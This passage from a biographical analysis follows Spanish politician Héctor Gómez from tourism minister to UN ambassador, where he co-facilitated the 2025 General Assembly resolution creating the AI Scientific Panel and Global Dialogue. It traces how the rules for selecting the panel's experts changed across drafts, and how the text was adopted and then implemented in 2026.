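Gómez was more closely associated with the Palma declaration on tourism, which EU ministers adopted in Mallorca on 31 October. He had told the European Parliament in September that he wanted a better balance between tourists and residents, and the declaration has a similar aim. The day before the meeting, he opened a European tourism forum in Palma, where he called for common rules on short-term rentals. He also said tourism should no longer be judged only by the number of visitors, a view he had taken at Turespaña.

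But he was not going to attend the ministers' meeting itself, according to an Efe news agency report in Noudiari, *El ministro de Turismo constata un cambio de flujos de turistas* (2023). The most likely reason is that Princess Leonor, the heir to the throne, turned 18 that day and was due to swear loyalty to the constitution before both houses of parliament in Madrid. Morillo presented the declaration to the press instead, and Eunews mistakenly called her the minister.

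The declaration asks the Commission to "consider the need" for various kinds of support and commits governments to encourage good practice, measure the social effects of tourism and meet regularly. It has no budget and is not binding. The Council of the EU's draft 2026 conclusions on tourism, *Construcción de un turismo sostenible y competitivo para el futuro*, cite it among the texts they build on.

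### The July election and departure from government

Gómez headed the PSOE list in Santa Cruz de Tenerife in the July election, and his two roles overlapped during the campaign. On 8 July he made an official visit to Puerto de la Cruz, in northern Tenerife, inspected repairs to a seawater pool complex and praised the town's hotel occupancy. Tenerife Weekly's *Hector Gomez highlights hotel occupancy in Puerto de la Cruz* (2023) introduced him as the minister and, two sentences later, as the head of the list.

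Gómez won his seat again. The result is weak evidence of his personal appeal, because the first candidate on the list of a party as large as the PSOE is almost certain to be elected.

Sánchez won enough support to stay in power and formed a new government in November. He left Gómez out and gave the ministry, without its trade responsibilities, to Hereu, a former mayor of Barcelona. Ángel Víctor Torres, who had won the Canarian party leadership in 2017, joined the cabinet at the same time, so the islands kept a minister. Sánchez gave no public reason for replacing Gómez, but he may have wanted a more prominent politician from the Canaries, just as he had wanted someone more prominent to lead the group in Congress. Gómez was an ordinary deputy again for a few weeks, until the government sent him to New York.

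## Ambassador to the United Nations and co-facilitator of the AI resolution

On 5 December 2023 the cabinet appointed Gómez ambassador to the United Nations in New York, effective the next day. The foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, had proposed him (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto 1023/2023, de 5 de diciembre*, 2023). The post had been vacant since June, when Agustín Santos Maraver resigned to run for Congress, second on the list of Yolanda Díaz's left-wing coalition, Sumar. Spain had held the EU Council presidency for five months without a permanent ambassador in New York. Gómez then presented his credentials to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

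Gómez was one of several former ministers whom Sánchez sent abroad. The journalist Eduardo González (2023) pointed out that the cabinet sent Miquel Iceta, until recently the culture minister, to UNESCO in Paris at the same meeting where it appointed Gómez. Iceta replaced José Manuel Rodríguez Uribes, another former culture minister. Former health minister Carmen Montón was already at the Organization of American States, and former education minister Isabel Celaá was at the Holy See.

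### A politician in a diplomat's post

According to The Diplomat in Spain, Gómez was the first non-diplomat to hold the New York post since Spain's return to democracy, and only the second since Spain joined the UN in 1955. The first was Manuel Aznar, a journalist who held the post under Franco and whose grandson José María Aznar later became prime minister.

The claim about the democratic period is consistent with the official list of ambassadors in *Our history*, from Spain's Foreign Ministry. All of Gómez's predecessors since the 1970s were career diplomats, though some were also politicians. Fernando Morán and Carlos Westendorp had been foreign ministers in Socialist governments, and Jorge Moragas had run the office of the conservative prime minister Mariano Rajoy. The count for the Franco years looks too low, since José Félix de Lequerica, the first ambassador on the list, had been mayor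 of Bilbao and Franco's foreign minister and does not seem to have been a career diplomat either.

The dates on the list suggest the post was political long before Gómez arrived. The governing party changed in 1996, 2004, 2011 and 2018, and each time a new ambassador took over within about a year. Juan Antonio Yáñez-Barnuevo left in 1996, when the Socialists lost power, and returned in 2004, when they regained it.

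There is still a reasonable case against sending politicians. Much of an ambassador's work at the UN depends on knowing procedure and having contacts in other missions, and career diplomats spend decades acquiring both. Gómez had never worked in an embassy. An ambassadorship can also be a consolation prize for a minister who has lost a job, and his appointment a few weeks after he left the cabinet invites that suspicion. If governments often appoint politicians, they leave fewer senior posts for career diplomats.

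On the other hand, an ambassador speaks for a government, and someone the prime minister knows well may get a quicker answer from Madrid. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, also works a little like a parliament without a majority, which Gómez knew from leading the Socialist group in Congress. He had also sat in the Council of Europe's assembly, and could rely on professional staff for procedure. These arguments are stronger for Gómez than for most former ministers, but there is no evidence that Sánchez chose him because of them.

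### The ordinary work

The mission's main tasks are to attend UN meetings, defend Spain's position in them and help Spaniards get jobs in UN agencies, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *About us* page. Spain is the eleventh largest contributor to the UN's regular budget and the tenth largest to peacekeeping. It last sat on the Security Council in 2015 and 2016, so Gómez can address the Council when it opens a debate to other countries, but he cannot vote there. His influence has been mostly in the General Assembly.

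The ministry's website still listed him as ambassador in July 2026. If another party forms the next government, past practice suggests it will replace him within a year or so.

### What a co-facilitator does

Gómez is best known for co-facilitating the UN's AI resolution, a job he began in November 2024. Two months earlier, UN members had agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance. An advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023 had recommended both (IISD, 2025). The compact left most practical questions open, such as who would choose the experts and what the meetings should produce.

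Philémon Yang, the President of the General Assembly, asked Gómez and Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador, to settle these questions as co-facilitators. Co-facilitators hear what each delegation wants, write a draft, and revise it in response to objections until no government will block it. They cannot impose anything, but because they write the drafts, they decide which objections to accommodate and when to stop revising.

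Gómez and Chan chaired the first consultation on 17 January 2025, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators* (2025). In February they attended an AI summit in Paris and then went to Geneva, where they met UN agencies already working on AI. They issued a paper on the main elements on 28 February and a first full draft, the "zero draft", on 19 March. Delegates discussed this draft at five meetings in April and May. Revisions followed on 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

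### Who chooses the experts

The rules for choosing the panel changed in every draft. They are a good example of what the negotiation was about, because whoever picks the experts has some influence over what they write.

| Version | Who chooses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints an Expert Committee of 20, and the Assembly elects an Advisory Committee of 40 | |
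| 15 May | An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 appoints 40 experts for three years | States elect half the committee and the Secretary-General appoints half |
| 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends a closed list of 40, and the Assembly appoints them | "Due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments and others |
| 24 June | The same, but without the word "closed" | No more than two experts of one nationality, and no UN staff |
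| 17 July | The same | No more than two from one institution; no limit by nationality and no mention of government nominations |
| 26 August | The same | No more than two of one nationality or institution; "due consideration" for government nominations |

Under the March draft, governments would have elected the larger committee but the Secretary-General would have appointed the more powerful one. The Expert Committee would have chosen the research topics, appointed the heads of the working groups and overseen everything the panel published, while the Advisory Committee contributed, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). (CADE is a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups.)

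The May draft merged the two committees into one panel, and the dispute shifted to the committee that would appoint it. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explained that the draft also proposed a "Plenary on AI", a new body of the Assembly that would meet twice a year and elect the governments' half of the appointment committee. The plan was balanced but cumbersome, because states would have had to set up the Plenary and elect half of the committee before the committee could appoint the panel.

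Gómez and Chan dropped both bodies three weeks later. The June draft, published as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), introduced the method that was kept, in which the Secretary-General proposes the names and the Assembly approves them.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), keeps the 40 members and the three-year terms. The Secretary-General must publish the criteria and invite applications, and the experts serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. This gives the Secretary-General most of the power over individual names. The Assembly can refuse the list, but a government that dislikes one expert has little choice but to accept or oppose the whole list.

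The limit by nationality matters because a limit by institution alone would have let a country with many strong universities and companies, such as the United States or China, fill a large part of the panel. The environmental scientist Amaj Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, objected that the rule could exclude some of the best candidates, which is probably true. But a panel with fifteen Americans would have had trouble persuading other governments that it was a world body.

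The panel's task also became narrower. Under the March draft, quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the experts would have assessed AI's capabilities and identified gaps in countries' capacity and biases in models. The final text requires them to summarise existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts in one annual report that informs policy without recommending any.

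### The silence procedure of July

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent the fourth revision to all missions, described it as the final draft and placed it under a silence procedure, meaning that the text would stand unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day. This procedure puts pressure on governments with minor complaints, because an objector has to be willing to hold up everyone else.

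At least one government almost certainly objected. The UN's timeline lists no fifth revision, but the text the Assembly adopted in August differs from the July version in two important places. It isn't clear who objected, so those changes are the best evidence.

First, the final text restored the nationality limit on experts and the reference to government nominations, which the United Nations text of 17 July had left out. This suits governments that wanted more say over the panel. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiated with China, had pressed for a meaningful part in nominations, according to its statement at the adoption (Group of 77, 2025). Iran went further and said that selection should stay firmly under states' authority.

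The second change concerned the outcome of the yearly meetings. The United Nations version of the 24 June revision proposed a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance. This was contentious, and the July text replaced it with a negotiated declaration. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, will only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes this as the most significant change from the July draft.

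The Group of 77 probably did not ask for the second change, since it wanted the meetings to have a clear outcome. The objections therefore probably came from more than one side. The changes gave some governments part of the extra control they wanted over the experts, and gave those wary of a UN text on AI governance a weaker commitment. The United States is an obvious candidate for the latter group, given what it said in 2026, but this is a guess.

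### Adoption without a vote

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, thanked both ambassadors and called the result balanced, although in June the group had said it could not support the draft as it then stood. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the agreement sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025).

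*The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, says the leadership of Gómez and Chan was key to the consensus. But a ministry is likely to praise its own ambassador, and delegations usually thank co-facilitators whatever they think of them. Better evidence of their leadership is that they kept the process going through six versions of the text and brought back a bloc that had rejected one version. How they divided the work is not public, so it would be wrong to give Gómez more than a share of the credit.

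The 193 members agreed to set up a panel and a meeting. Some accounts overstate this agreement, including Rahimi-Midani's, which said that all the members had reached consensus on how to govern AI. Adoption without a vote shows only that no government disliked the text enough to oppose it openly that day.

The resolution excludes military AI. The June draft mentioned this limit only in describing the Global Digital Compact, but the final text applies it to everything the panel and the meetings do. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) asked how this would work for technology with both civilian and military uses. This is difficult because the same general-purpose model can help a company find flaws in its own software and help an army attack someone else's. The panel can presumably study the model and its civilian risks, but it would have to leave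 out the military uses that worry many governments most.

### Civil society's objections

Global Partners Digital, a human rights and technology group, liked the May draft but disliked the June one. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the group complained that the new method of choosing experts gave states too much power and that the yearly meeting had less room for outside groups. It also opposed the military exclusion and wanted explicit links to the UN's human rights office and its procedures for reviewing countries' records.

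The final text met few of these demands. It did not restore the appointment committee, and it made the military exclusion stricter. Human rights is one of the seven topics for the yearly meetings, but the text includes no link to the human rights office. Outside groups can take part in the meetings, while the 2027 consultations are for governments, which have to take other contributions into account. The text did improve on conflicts of interest, which the June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose. The final version requires disclosure both when they apply and after their appointment.

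Critics also disliked how the negotiation was run. Rahimi-Midani wrote that civil society, academics and companies were invited only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The UN's timeline also shows two sessions for outside groups, on 18 February and 2 April, along with three weeks in February for written submissions. Neither session came after the May draft, when the text changed most.

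Funding is a further problem. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, including from companies. These contributions must be made public, which makes donors' influence easier to spot but does not prevent it. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, warned that the UN office involved already relied heavily on such contributions and needed clear rules for vetting them.

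### Gómez's views on AI

Gómez discussed AI in an interview for Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?* (2025), while the negotiation was still under way. "AI is going so fast," he said. He called it a giant leap in the speed at which people get information and thought it could contribute a great deal to a better society. He wanted regulation to strike a balance that lets the whole world develop fairly and respects human rights.

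He was most definite that the world could not depend on a company, a university or a country to host meetings, and said it needed "an organized framework for action". This is a fair criticism of the AI summits, where the host government sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. The resolution only partly addresses it, since the new meeting lasts at most two days a year and takes place alongside other UN events.

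Gómez wanted experts from each field to identify the weak points first, and he left open whether regulation should follow. He also said the big technology companies had taken part and agreed that AI needed governance. They gave up little by agreeing, because the panel cannot regulate anyone. He said "everybody who wanted to participate" could join the online consultations, which is hard to reconcile with critics' account of two short sessions.

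The article's tone is much more alarmed than the ambassador's. The magazine wrote that the world could face a superhuman intelligence "running wild" by September 2025, and included warnings from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In his quoted remarks, Gómez worried about speed, fairness and rights, and did not mention machines escaping human control.

### The panel and the Geneva meeting in 2026

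Guterres chose the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). When the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a vote. Its representative called the panel and the yearly meeting a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

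Ukraine abstained because of one expert, whom Russia had nominated. It said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine supported the panel but could not vote against one member alone.

After the vote, Spain's representative, presumably Gómez, spoke on behalf of Spain and Costa Rica. He quoted Sánchez's line that AI may be unstoppable but cannot be ungovernable, and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, planned for Madrid in April.

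Bengio, whose warnings had appeared in the Envoy article, and the journalist Maria Ressa became the panel's co-chairs. They briefed the Assembly on 19 June. The first full Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and delegates discussed the panel's first report. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the process, so Gómez no longer had a formal role.

The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary carries less political weight because governments do not negotiate it. The harder bargaining is due around the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, when its co-chairs must seek the common understandings that governments could not turn into a declaration in July 2025. The Assembly may also decide during its 2027–28 session whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.
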